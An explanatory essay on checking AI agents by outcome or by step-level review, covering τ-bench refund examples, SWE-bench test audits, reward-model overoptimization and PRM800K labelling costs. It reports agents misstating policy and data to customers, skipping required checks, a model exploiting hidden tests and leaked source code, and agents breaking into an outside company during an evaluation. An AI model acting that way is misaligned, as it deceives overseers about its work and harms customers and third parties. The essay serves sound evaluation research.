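# Checking Only Results or Reviewing Every Step of an AI Agent's Work: Costs and Blind Spots

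## What is being checked, and against what standard

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as querying databases, running commands, editing files or writing to customers, and continuing based on what comes back. Companies use agents in customer service, programming and research, and someone has to judge whether the work was good. One way is to check only the result. For example, a program can run the test suite on the agent's code, or compare a database with the one a correct agent would have left. The other way is to read how the agent reached the result and judge the steps. This takes far more labour, but some failures don't show in the result.

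A run's trajectory is the full record of its messages, written reasoning, tool calls (requests to outside software, such as a booking system) and tool results. A step is one unit of a trajectory that gets its own verdict. It is usually a line in a mathematics solution, while in customer service it may be a database query, a booking change or a message to the customer. In *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), three models acting as customer-service agents averaged 23 to 28 turns per run, including seven to nine tool calls.

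An agent's report of its result is also part of the trajectory, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked. In this example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Four levels of review

Reviewers can check a run at four depths, each usually taking more labour than the one before. The shallowest is the outcome check, an automatic verdict based only on the final answer, the final state or the test results. Most of the human work is writing the tests or the expected answer at the start, and checking each further run then takes a little computing time.

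In a final-product review, a person inspects what the run produced without reading how the agent produced it. For a refund, that means opening the customer's account and checking the booking, the amount and the card that received the money. The reviewer may notice things that nobody wrote a test for, but has to repeat the inspection for every run.

In step review, a person or a model reads the trajectory and judges its steps. In a shorter form, called first-error labelling, the reviewer takes the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, chose this rule for the mathematics solutions in PRM800K, OpenAI's set of 800,000 step labels. They reasoned that a reviewer without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to call a solution wrong, so labelling up to that point takes about as much work as judging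 the whole solution.

Labeling only the first error suits proofs, where one false line can invalidate everything after it, but it suits agents less well. An agent that sends a bad search query can notice the empty result and try again, so its first error may do no harm. And if a run contains two separate faults, such as a skipped security check and a later false statement, the label records only the earlier one.

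The most detailed kind of check gives every step a label, and the labels can include more than right and wrong. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous steps, such as those that were subtly misleading or that made a poor but technically valid suggestion. This lets whoever uses the data later decide whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative.

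### The gold judgement, and five runs of a refund agent

All of these reviews stand in for the gold judgement, which is the verdict a careful, fully informed expert would give on the run. Developers can rarely get that verdict for every run, so they score all the runs with a proxy that is easier to compute, and they may also train on it. Anthropic's engineers suggest testing whether a task has a usable gold judgement by asking whether two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict.

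The running example is a simplified version of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. At the end, a program compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. Of these two checks, the example keeps only the database comparison.

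A customer paid $480 by credit card for two economy tickets, the airline cancelled the flight, and she wants a refund. Under the policy, the agent must verify her identity, get the reservation number and the reason for cancelling, read back the details, and get a clear yes before it changes anything. Economy passengers can cancel for a refund within 24 hours of booking, if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if their travel insurance covers the reason. The refund may go to the original card or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The cancellation rules follow τ-bench's airline policy, and the identity check and gift-card option come from its retail policy. The expected database shows a cancelled reservation and $480 returned to the credit card.

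| Run | What the agent does | Gold verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Follows the policy throughout and refunds $480 to the credit card | Pass |
| B | Makes the same refund but never checks the customer's identity | Fail |
| C | Acts as in run A, but tells the customer that economy tickets are refundable at any time before departure | Fail |
| D | Follows the procedure but refunds $240, the fare of one passenger | Fail |
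| E | Follows the policy and, at the customer's request, refunds $480 to a gift card on her profile | Pass |

Run D is a clear case. In run B the caller happened to be the account holder, so nobody was harmed, but an agent that habitually acts this way will eventually cancel a flight for someone who isn't. In run C the customer got her money but was left with a false belief about the rules, which she may rely on when she buys her next ticket. Cao and colleagues distinguish between policy compliance, which concerns what the agent did, and policy faithfulness, which concerns what it told the customer about the rules.

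The fault in Run E is in the task, whose writer forgot to specify where the customer wants her money. Yao and colleagues describe the same problem, in which an instruction leaves out the payment method and the simulated customer answers differently between trials. They reran and rewrote their tasks until they could find no such ambiguity.

The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, has a task in which a distressed customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The policy forbids this, so the model is expected to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model instead upgraded the cabin, which the policy allows for any ticket, and then changed the flights, which it allows for any ticket above basic economy. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate in that announcement and a loophole in its guide to evaluations, and concedes that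 clever routes around intended constraints could count as gaming the rules in other settings. An airline that sells basic economy cheaply because nobody can change it might well agree that this was a failure. The gold judgement is only as definite as the policy behind it, and two honest experts could disagree about this case. Run E avoids the difficulty because its policy explicitly names the gift card.

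The verdicts in the table are also all-or-nothing, so run C fails for its false sentence just as run D fails for the missing $240. Cao and colleagues use the same strict rule, list it as a limitation of their method, and suggest a graded scale weighted by operational risk. One advantage of a single pass-or-fail standard is that its results can be counted.

### The gap between proxy and gold

The outcome check can err by passing a run that fails the gold judgement (a hidden failure) or by failing a run that passes it (a false failure). A hidden failure closely resembles what research on programming agents calls a hack, which *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines as a solution that scores high on the proxy tests and low on a gold test suite.

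Let p be the share of all runs that pass the outcome check, h the share of those passes that are hidden failures, and f the share of the fails that are false failures. The runs that deserve to pass are the sound passes plus the false failures, so the share g that passes the gold judgement is

g = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

and subtracting this from p leaves the proxy–gold gap:

p − g = p·h − (1 − p)·f

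Hidden failures make the agent look better than it is and false failures make it look worse, so the gap reflects only the difference between the two. If 600 of 1,000 runs pass, and 20% of the passes are hidden failures while 30% of the fails are false failures, there are 120 of each. The gap is then zero and the 60% pass rate is correct, but the check has misjudged 240 runs. This may not matter for a headline figure, but it matters a good deal to anyone who relies on individual verdicts to release refunds or choose runs for training a model.

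Cao and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for violations in runs that had passed on τ-bench. GPT-5 passed 60% of its airline runs, but only 44% of its runs passed with no violation flagged, so p·h is 0.16 and h is about 27%. For Mistral-Large-3 on the same tasks, the figures were 40% and 9%, so h is 78%. The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline passes by hand and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, so false alarms inflate h only slightly. They did not check the unflagged passes in the same way, so the number of violations the judge missed is unknown.

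Their procedure can only remove passes, so it estimates the first term of the formula and leaves the second at zero. For GPT-5's airline runs, the two terms would cancel if 40% of the fails were false failures. The *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set on Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. A faulty task can produce a false pass as easily as a false failure, so this count does not give a value for f, but it makes zero hard to believe. Estimating the true gap requires reviewing samples of both the fails and the passes.

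### Why training can open the gap

Training changes the gap between a check's verdicts and those of experts, so developers can't measure it once and correct for it. Training makes whatever scored well more frequent, and a run can score well because the work was good or because the check erred in its favour. Yao and colleagues note that their check can pass an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. An agent that never asks for confirmation therefore loses nothing on the check and uses fewer of the 30 actions allowed per task. If such runs are rare before training, experts who compare the check with their own verdicts will find close agreement. But rewarding the agent on that check for long enough could make skipping confirmation the norm while the pass rate climbs.

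This is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure tracks quality under the conditions in which people first examined it, and pressure to raise the measure changes those conditions.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured an effect that others had often observed. When they optimized a language model against a proxy score, the gold score, which stood in for human judgment, rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept improving. The proxies were reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to provide the gold score. They trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on that model's preferences. Then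 they optimized the language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from the initial model's) and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data both raised gold scores.

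Some of the shortfall comes from selecting on noise. Suppose that the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Part of a high proxy score is then luck, and the real gain is the apparent gain times Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)), or half the apparent gain when the variances are equal. This kind of noise exaggerates progress but cannot turn it into decline. Gao and colleagues point out that the fall in the gold score needs a further explanation, either noise with a different distribution or a kind of answer that the proxy systematically scores wrongly.

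Their gold standard was also a model, so people might not have seen the same decline. The same doubt applies to *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), where one model's proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972 between training steps 320 and 460 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The paper warns against reading this as a loss of quality as people would judge it. Programming allows a stricter test because a computer can run the code. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), the proxy was a simple formula over surface features of a program, fitted once to 1,600 samples from the untrained model and then frozen. During training, the proxy score rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The reward from running the programs peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the model settled on worthless snippets of about 17 tokens. A matching run with a proxy anchored to execution results ended at 0.397.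 These figures come from a single random seed, and a crude formula is easier to game than a good test suite.

An imperfect proxy does not always ruin training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model against several flawed verifiers while an exact verifier scored every attempt. With one flawed verifier, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With a language model as the judge, the true reward rose from 0.731 to 0.865. An average error rate measured before training would not by itself distinguish these cases, because the damage depends on whether the model can find and exploit the errors.

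More gold labels increase the gain that optimization can achieve, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no further gain and may do harm. Raising log M by one takes about 2.7 times as many labels.

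## Checking only the result: what it costs and which failures it misses

### How developers build an outcome check

An outcome check needs something to compare the result with. The simplest case is a mathematics question with one right answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with integer answers. A program checked whether each solution's final answer exactly matched the stored one. The paper also used the Game of 24, in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals 24. Several expressions can be right, so the program checked that the equation held and used each given number once.

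Software can be right in many more ways, so developers judge it by running tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for programming agents, takes its problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in it. Each problem pairs a report with the code change that resolved it, known as the reference patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests for each problem. One set fails on the original code and passes after a correct fix. The other passes before and after a correct fix, so it can catch a fix that breaks something else. The agent sees the report and the original code but not the tests, and its fix must pass all of them.

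For an agent that changes records, the thing to compare with is an expected database, as in the refund example.

In all of these cases, someone works out beforehand what a correct result looks like. If that takes F hours for a task and grading a run takes c hours, checking n runs takes an average of F/n + c hours per run. Since c is close to zero, the average keeps falling as the developer repeats the task.

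For N questions with n solutions each and an average of m steps per solution, Yu and colleagues calculated that judging every step takes about N·n·m labels and judging every final answer takes N·n. If all the solutions to a question can be graded against one known answer, N labels are enough. GSM8K gave them 7,473 questions, with 100 solutions to each and 4.5 steps per solution. They graded all 747,300 solutions against the 7,473 stored answers, while labelling the steps would take 2,619,923 annotations, 350 times as many. For the Game of 24, they counted one outcome label per solution, so the ratio was only four to one, the average number of steps.

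These are counts of labels, not working hours. A program assigned the step labels in the Game of 24, and GPT-4 assigned those in GSM8K. An expected database or a set of software tests also takes far longer to write than an integer. But the counts do show how the work grows with the number of runs. If a company runs 100 refund tasks 50 times each, at 25 turns per run, it has 125,000 turns to label if it reviews every step, or 100 expected databases to write if it checks only results. Doubling the number of runs would double the turns to label without adding any databases.

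### When the tests are wrong

A fault in the check recurs on every run, so the saving depends on someone having written the check properly in the first place. SWE-bench avoided most of that work by reusing tests that programmers had written for their own purposes. Such tests confirm that one particular change works, but they are often unreliable for judging a different solution to the same problem.

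In 2024, OpenAI tried to fix this by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three engineers to a problem, and keeping 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. That makes 5,097 reviews, or about ten for each problem kept. *UTBoost* (2025), which proposes a way to add tests to the benchmark, reports that 93 engineers took part. The review took a lot of labour, but little per verdict, since running a single model 64 times on each of the 500 problems produces 32,000 verdicts.

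In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI still found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. These were problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one problem is to make a program that draws class diagrams use Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a solution that uses a different one fails before the tests run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

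Nearly all of this produces false failures. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and those are likely to include more unfair tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) likewise notes that such a sample reveals how tests go wrong, but that measuring how often they do requires a representative sample. The audit still shows that at least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty.

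A model can pass an unfair test if it already knows what the test checks for. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems its staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Its patch may have been good, but passing was better evidence of the model's memory than of its skill, and someone who saw only the test result couldn't have known that.

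OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts raised the number to 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken task that the filter hadn't flagged.

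Most of the fault categories were again ones that cause good work to fail, such as overly strict tests and prompts that omit a requirement. But the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they can't all be impossible to pass, and the ones it passed make up at least 10% of the benchmark. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the tests may have been too easy.

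### Incomplete work that passes

Tests that cover too little of the requested feature let incomplete fixes pass undetected. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the AI-assisted review found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, while it was the fault engineers chose most often in 9.4%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the problem is more common. It reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and calls lenient tests "the most common issue". The post later says the same about task descriptions that demand more than the tests check, so it is poor evidence for a ranking, but its examples are more useful. One task asks for users to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task's tests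 repeat a bug in the original code, so an agent that follows the description fails.

*UTBoost* identified 26 SWE-bench Verified problems with insufficient tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites this work for the estimate that agents can pass without fixing the reported fault on 5.3% of problems in Verified and 7.7% in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. In one case, the tests for a function called PolyFit used only data in which both x and y had missing values, and an incorrect patch passed.

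The obvious remedy is to add more tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) does this in two stages. It first finds the code that a patch affects and writes tests that exercise it. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests to reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%. This is a share of patches, so it can't be compared directly with the 5.3% of problems. Some of the rejected patches may also have been correct. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 problems and found that in 53 of them the added tests were tied to the behaviour of the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests, but the finding shows how easily tests added to catch more wrong patches can reject correct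 ones.

Even so, wider outcome checks catch incomplete work better than they catch other hidden failures. The fault is in the product itself, so a test will expose it if a person or program comes up with the right case to try.

### Broken procedure behind a correct database

The airline figures given earlier for GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 come from a larger comparison by Cao and colleagues, who checked whether agents broke rules while reaching correct results on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It received the full transcript, the policy and the expected result, and identified the turn where anything went wrong.

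The researchers called a pass a corrupt success if the judge found a fault on any of six points. Four concern the agent's integrity: whether it complied with the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done and reported data accurately. The other two are whether it respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered the customer's direct questions. The researchers also recalculated Pass^4, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all four attempts, after removing the corrupt successes.

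| Agent and domain | Runs passed | Passes judged corrupt | Pass^4 | Pass^4 without corrupt passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

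If only the result counts, Mistral-Large-3 scores 68% on the retail tasks and Kimi-K2-Thinking scores 61%. Once the corrupt passes are removed, Mistral-Large-3 drops to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking to 27%. Removing them lowers Pass^4 even more, because one violation in four attempts disqualifies the task. GPT-5 lost 27% of its retail passes but 59% of the retail tasks it had passed on all four attempts. The second figure matters more to a shop that handles the same request every day.

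Some of the violations would have mattered a good deal to a real airline. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as "regular", but still described her as a Gold member in its summary when it handed the case to a human colleague. The colleague might well have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The run passed because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flights but told the customer that one of them left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 11 p.m. It also switched to another payment method without asking when the customer's chosen one was refused.

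All of the percentages depend on the judge. To test it, Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 judgements by hand and agreed with 134. When they read the 131 flagged airline passes, they rejected only seven of the judge's verdicts. In most of these the judge had misread the conversation, for instance by taking an explicit refusal for an approval, and in the rest it had blamed the agent for something the simulation did. The readers had designed the criteria themselves, however, and they did not read the retail passes in the same exhaustive way. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, and if it tends to overlook its own kind of mistake, then 27% is too low. (How reliable such judges are in general is a separate question.)

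The hand reading also turned up faults in the benchmark. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, to change it or to add insurance, and offered her a new booking for $186. She agreed, but the simulated customer's message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent never got to make the booking. The database stayed as it was and the run passed. With one more turn, the agent would have made a booking that the policy permits, and it would have failed, because the comparison treated any change to the database as an error. The task's written conditions were narrower and forbade only cancelling or changing the old reservation. (The judge had a fair complaint about this run as well, since the agent had tried to transfer a customer who had told it not to.)

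Even comparing the whole database would miss violations that leave it unchanged, such as a false statement to the customer or a look at somebody else's account. Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading data, writing data and communicating, and only writing changes the database. An access log, which records every tool call in order, covers reading too. A program can search the log for a refund with no identity check before it, so nobody has to read the conversation.

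The researchers used a similar comparison to test the judge. When the judge reported that an agent had done something unnecessary or forbidden, a program compared the agent's actions with those the task expected. The program found at least one extra action in 60 of 67 reports of an unnecessary call and in 155 of 171 reports of a forbidden one. These results are encouraging, but the program checked only runs the judge had already flagged. On its own, the program would also have flagged the new booking for the customer with the emergency.

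Logs help less with checking what the agent says. A program could catch the 5 p.m. flight by comparing the prices and times in a message with those the tools returned. A misstated rule is harder to catch, because the agent can get it wrong in many ways. In the airline passes that the researchers read, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of the violations by GPT-5, 55% of those by Mistral-Large-3 and 65% of those by Kimi-K2-Thinking. To catch most of these statements, a person or a model has to read the messages.

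### Passing by attacking the test

An agent can also pass by exploiting the check itself. This can change its score enormously, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to do better without solving the task as intended. On its standard set-up, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated.

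METR (2026) gives three estimates of the horizon. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, at least 24 times as long. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, but this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its best competitors, whereas the 270-hour figure alone would suggest a much larger lead.

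The lower figure treats cheating attempts as failures only when METR detected them, so any undetected cheating would make it too high. It could also be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Hidden tests are the usual defence against this, and here the model attacked them. In one task, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. A second set of tests, stored where the agent can't reach it, would catch a program that fits only the leaked tests, but not a correct answer that the agent had copied, because a correct answer passes any fair test regardless of where it came from.

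Access logs are more promising because, if the environment keeps them, they record when an agent opens a forbidden file. But someone still has to decide in advance which files are forbidden, and a program can find disallowed strategies only if someone has written a rule against them. A log check will therefore work best against known tricks, and a new one is likely to go unnoticed until someone reads how the agent passed.

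### Wrong steps inside solved tasks

Some errors along the way don't affect the final result. They are hard to count in ordinary work, where nobody knows the right answer to each step. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by building tasks from small problems with known answers. Teams of AI agents work through a series of escape rooms. Each room contains puzzles, and each puzzle takes a chain of actions, such as solving a clue, reading an instrument, calling a tool and applying the result. Because the answers are known, a program can label every action as right or wrong. The researchers ran 200 rooms with five models in various settings and collected 5,200 labelled trajectories.

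A failed action is silent if the agents still solved the puzzle. Silent failures made up 7.7% of all failed actions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, between 9% and 12.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and 30.4% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's high share seems to come largely from badly formatted output. About a third of its formatting errors were silent, compared with only 1.5% of its wrong answers to clues. These percentages are shares of failed actions rather than solved puzzles, so they can't be compared with the 27% to 78% from τ-bench.

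Whether an error was silent depended largely on where it occurred. A mistake in the last action, which applies the result, always spoiled the puzzle, but choosing the wrong puzzle to work on never did in the four models that made this mistake. Ma and colleagues suggest that such a choice harms the longer plan but not the current puzzle. If so, checking the whole room might catch an error that checking the puzzle misses.

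It is less clear that these runs should fail. If an agent misreads an instrument, notices, and reads it again, a careful expert would probably pass the run. The case for failing a run is stronger when the agent was lucky, such as when it reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem by wrong reasoning.

An outcome check can find such errors if it also tests intermediate results, which is how MAADBench got its labels. This takes about N·m expected answers, which is more than N but still doesn't grow with the number of runs. It works because the designers fixed the sequence of actions in advance. A programming agent chooses its own route, and two good runs may have no intermediate result in common, so no one can list the expected answers beforehand.

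### Damage outside the inspected state

A check of the agent's assigned task can also miss harm done elsewhere. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. A score for the assigned task generally doesn't measure effects on third parties, and an agent may do the task better by going where it shouldn't.

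Comparing the whole system before and after a run, and not only the database, would reveal deleted files or new accounts on any machine the developer controls. A network log would show whether the agent had contacted an outside address. If the task needs no outside contact, any such connection may be enough to fail the run automatically. If the task does need it, the log may not show whether the connection did any harm, and the evidence for that may be on someone else's computers.

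A wider comparison picks up more harmless changes. Programs constantly write temporary files and update timestamps, and an agent may make a legitimate booking that nobody foresaw. Someone has to list the allowed changes, and any that are left out can cause a correct run to be marked as a failure.

### The five refund runs

In the refund example from the previous section, these checks pass runs A, B and C, which all leave the database in the expected state, and fail runs D and E, which do not.

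| Run | Gold verdict | Database comparison | With two amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct refund | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: no identity check | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C: false statement about the rules | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| D: refund of $240 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| E: refund to a gift card, as requested | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The database comparison judges runs A and D correctly and the other three incorrectly. It passes 60% of the runs when only 40% should pass, so the proxy–gold gap is 20 percentage points. Two of the three passes are hidden failures and one of the two fails is a false failure, so the formula gives the same gap: 0.6 × 2/3 − 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2.

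The last column adds two changes. The first is a rule that searches the access log for an identity check before any refund, assuming that the agent makes this check through a tool. The developer writes the rule once, and it applies to every run of every refund task. It catches run B. The second change accepts a refund to a gift card on the customer's profile if she asked for one, which corrects the verdict on run E. In practice, the developer would write the customer's choice into the task, so that there is again only one expected result.

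The amended check misjudges one run instead of three. Its pass rate is still 60% and the gap is still 20 points, because it removed one hidden failure and one false failure, which offset each other. A developer who watched only the gap would think the amendment had made no difference.

Run C still passes. Its database and tool calls are identical to run A's, and the only difference is one false sentence to the customer. The developer could add a search for that sentence, but the next agent may word the mistake differently or get a different rule wrong.

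## Labelling every step of a mathematics solution: what PRM800K took and what it bought

Someone has to read the conversation to catch the false sentence in run C. OpenAI's PRM800K project, which had people read about 100,000 mathematics solutions line by line, left a fairly detailed record of what such reading involves. The project aimed to train a process reward model (PRM), which predicts whether each step of a solution is right. The cheaper alternative is an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether the whole solution is right and can learn from automatic answer checks.

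### How the labellers worked

The problems came from MATH, a set of competition-style questions whose final answers a program can check. Lightman and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to write its solutions one step per line, so each line could get its own label.

The instructions to labellers define the three labels more strictly than the paper's main text does. A neutral step is correct and reasonable in context, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative, which on a literal reading includes a correct result that skips too much working to be checked. Labellers saw the right final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method.

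One example in the released data asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model's first line restates the question, and the labeller marked it neutral. The third line equates 200,000 with 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the labeller marked that line negative.

In the first phase, the model generated several versions of each step and the labeller rated them all. If every version was bad, the labeller could write a better one. The solution then continued from a good step picked at random. This was slow and tedious. Many of the alternatives were nearly identical, and some solutions ran long with reasonable steps that made little progress, while others needed constant correction. The phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the final set.

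*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar disappointment in a smaller project at DeepMind. The researchers first asked annotators to correct faulty steps, but found it hard to explain precisely what a good correction looked like. They also had no easy way to measure whether annotators agreed on corrections, though they could measure agreement on labels. Both projects ended up having people judge steps rather than write them.

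In the second phase of PRM800K, the model generated whole solutions before labellers saw them, and labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. In each of ten rounds, the model generated several solutions to every problem, a program checked the final answers, and the current PRM ranked the solutions. Labellers received mostly wrong solutions that the PRM had rated highly. A wrong final answer means that at least one step is bad, so the PRM must have misjudged something in these solutions, and labelling them should improve it more than labelling obvious blunders. After each round, the researchers retrained the PRM on the new labels.

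Before the second phase, every labeller had to work through 30 screening questions on which the researchers had marked the steps that someone could reasonably call incorrect. Only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers then mixed another 10 to 20 such questions at random into each round. They used the results to drop labellers whose work had got worse and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

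The paper doesn't say how many candidates failed the screening. At DeepMind, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and 21 of 91 passed. Uesato and colleagues later discarded the work of four of these 21, which made up 21% of the training labels, because those four disagreed too often with other annotators.

### Labels and hours

The PRM800K labellers gave 1,085,590 ratings on 101,599 solutions, or about 10.7 per solution. For training, the researchers kept about 800,000 ratings on 75,000 solutions. They left out the other 26%, which were answers to quality-control questions and ratings on solutions that a labeller had been unable to finish.

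A labeller can rate several versions of the same step, so there can be more ratings than steps. In the greatest-common-factor example, the labeller gave seven ratings for three lines, one for each of the first two and five for different versions of the third, where the solution went wrong.

Lightman and colleagues report neither the price of the labelling nor the total hours it took. The total hours could be calculated from the released files, which record how long the labeller spent on each solution. The greatest-common-factor example took 278 seconds, or about 40 seconds per rating, but one solution is weak evidence of the average. The figures below therefore multiply all 101,599 solutions by an assumed time for each.

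| Assumed time per solution | Total labelling hours | Full-time years, at 1,800 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3,400 | 1.9 |
| 5 minutes | 8,500 | 4.7 |
| 10 minutes | 16,900 | 9.4 |

This leaves out the researchers' own time for writing instructions and marking up the control questions.

Labelling the steps of harder mathematics requires annotators who are harder to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark of open-ended problems at the frontier of what models can do. Mathematicians, most with advanced graduate training, labelled the steps of model solutions and had the official solutions for comparison. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours, although the benchmark is only for testing models and was not meant to supply training data on the scale of PRM800K.

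### When a whole verdict costs as much as a first error

Lightman and colleagues argue that those thousands of hours of step labelling are more work than outcome labelling would take only if the answers are easy to check.

Without an answer key, a reviewer has to find the first mistake before rejecting a solution, so noting where it is takes almost no extra work. Asking for a single verdict instead of a label on each step doesn't save work on a correct solution either, because the reviewer still has to check every step before approving it.

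The large savings in the previous section therefore come from the answer key. The 350-fold saving that Yu and colleagues calculated for GSM8K, for example, depended on a stored answer to each question. When there is no key and a person must judge each solution by its reasoning, the ratio in hours falls close to one. Lightman and colleagues expect this to be usual in fields more complex than school and competition mathematics.

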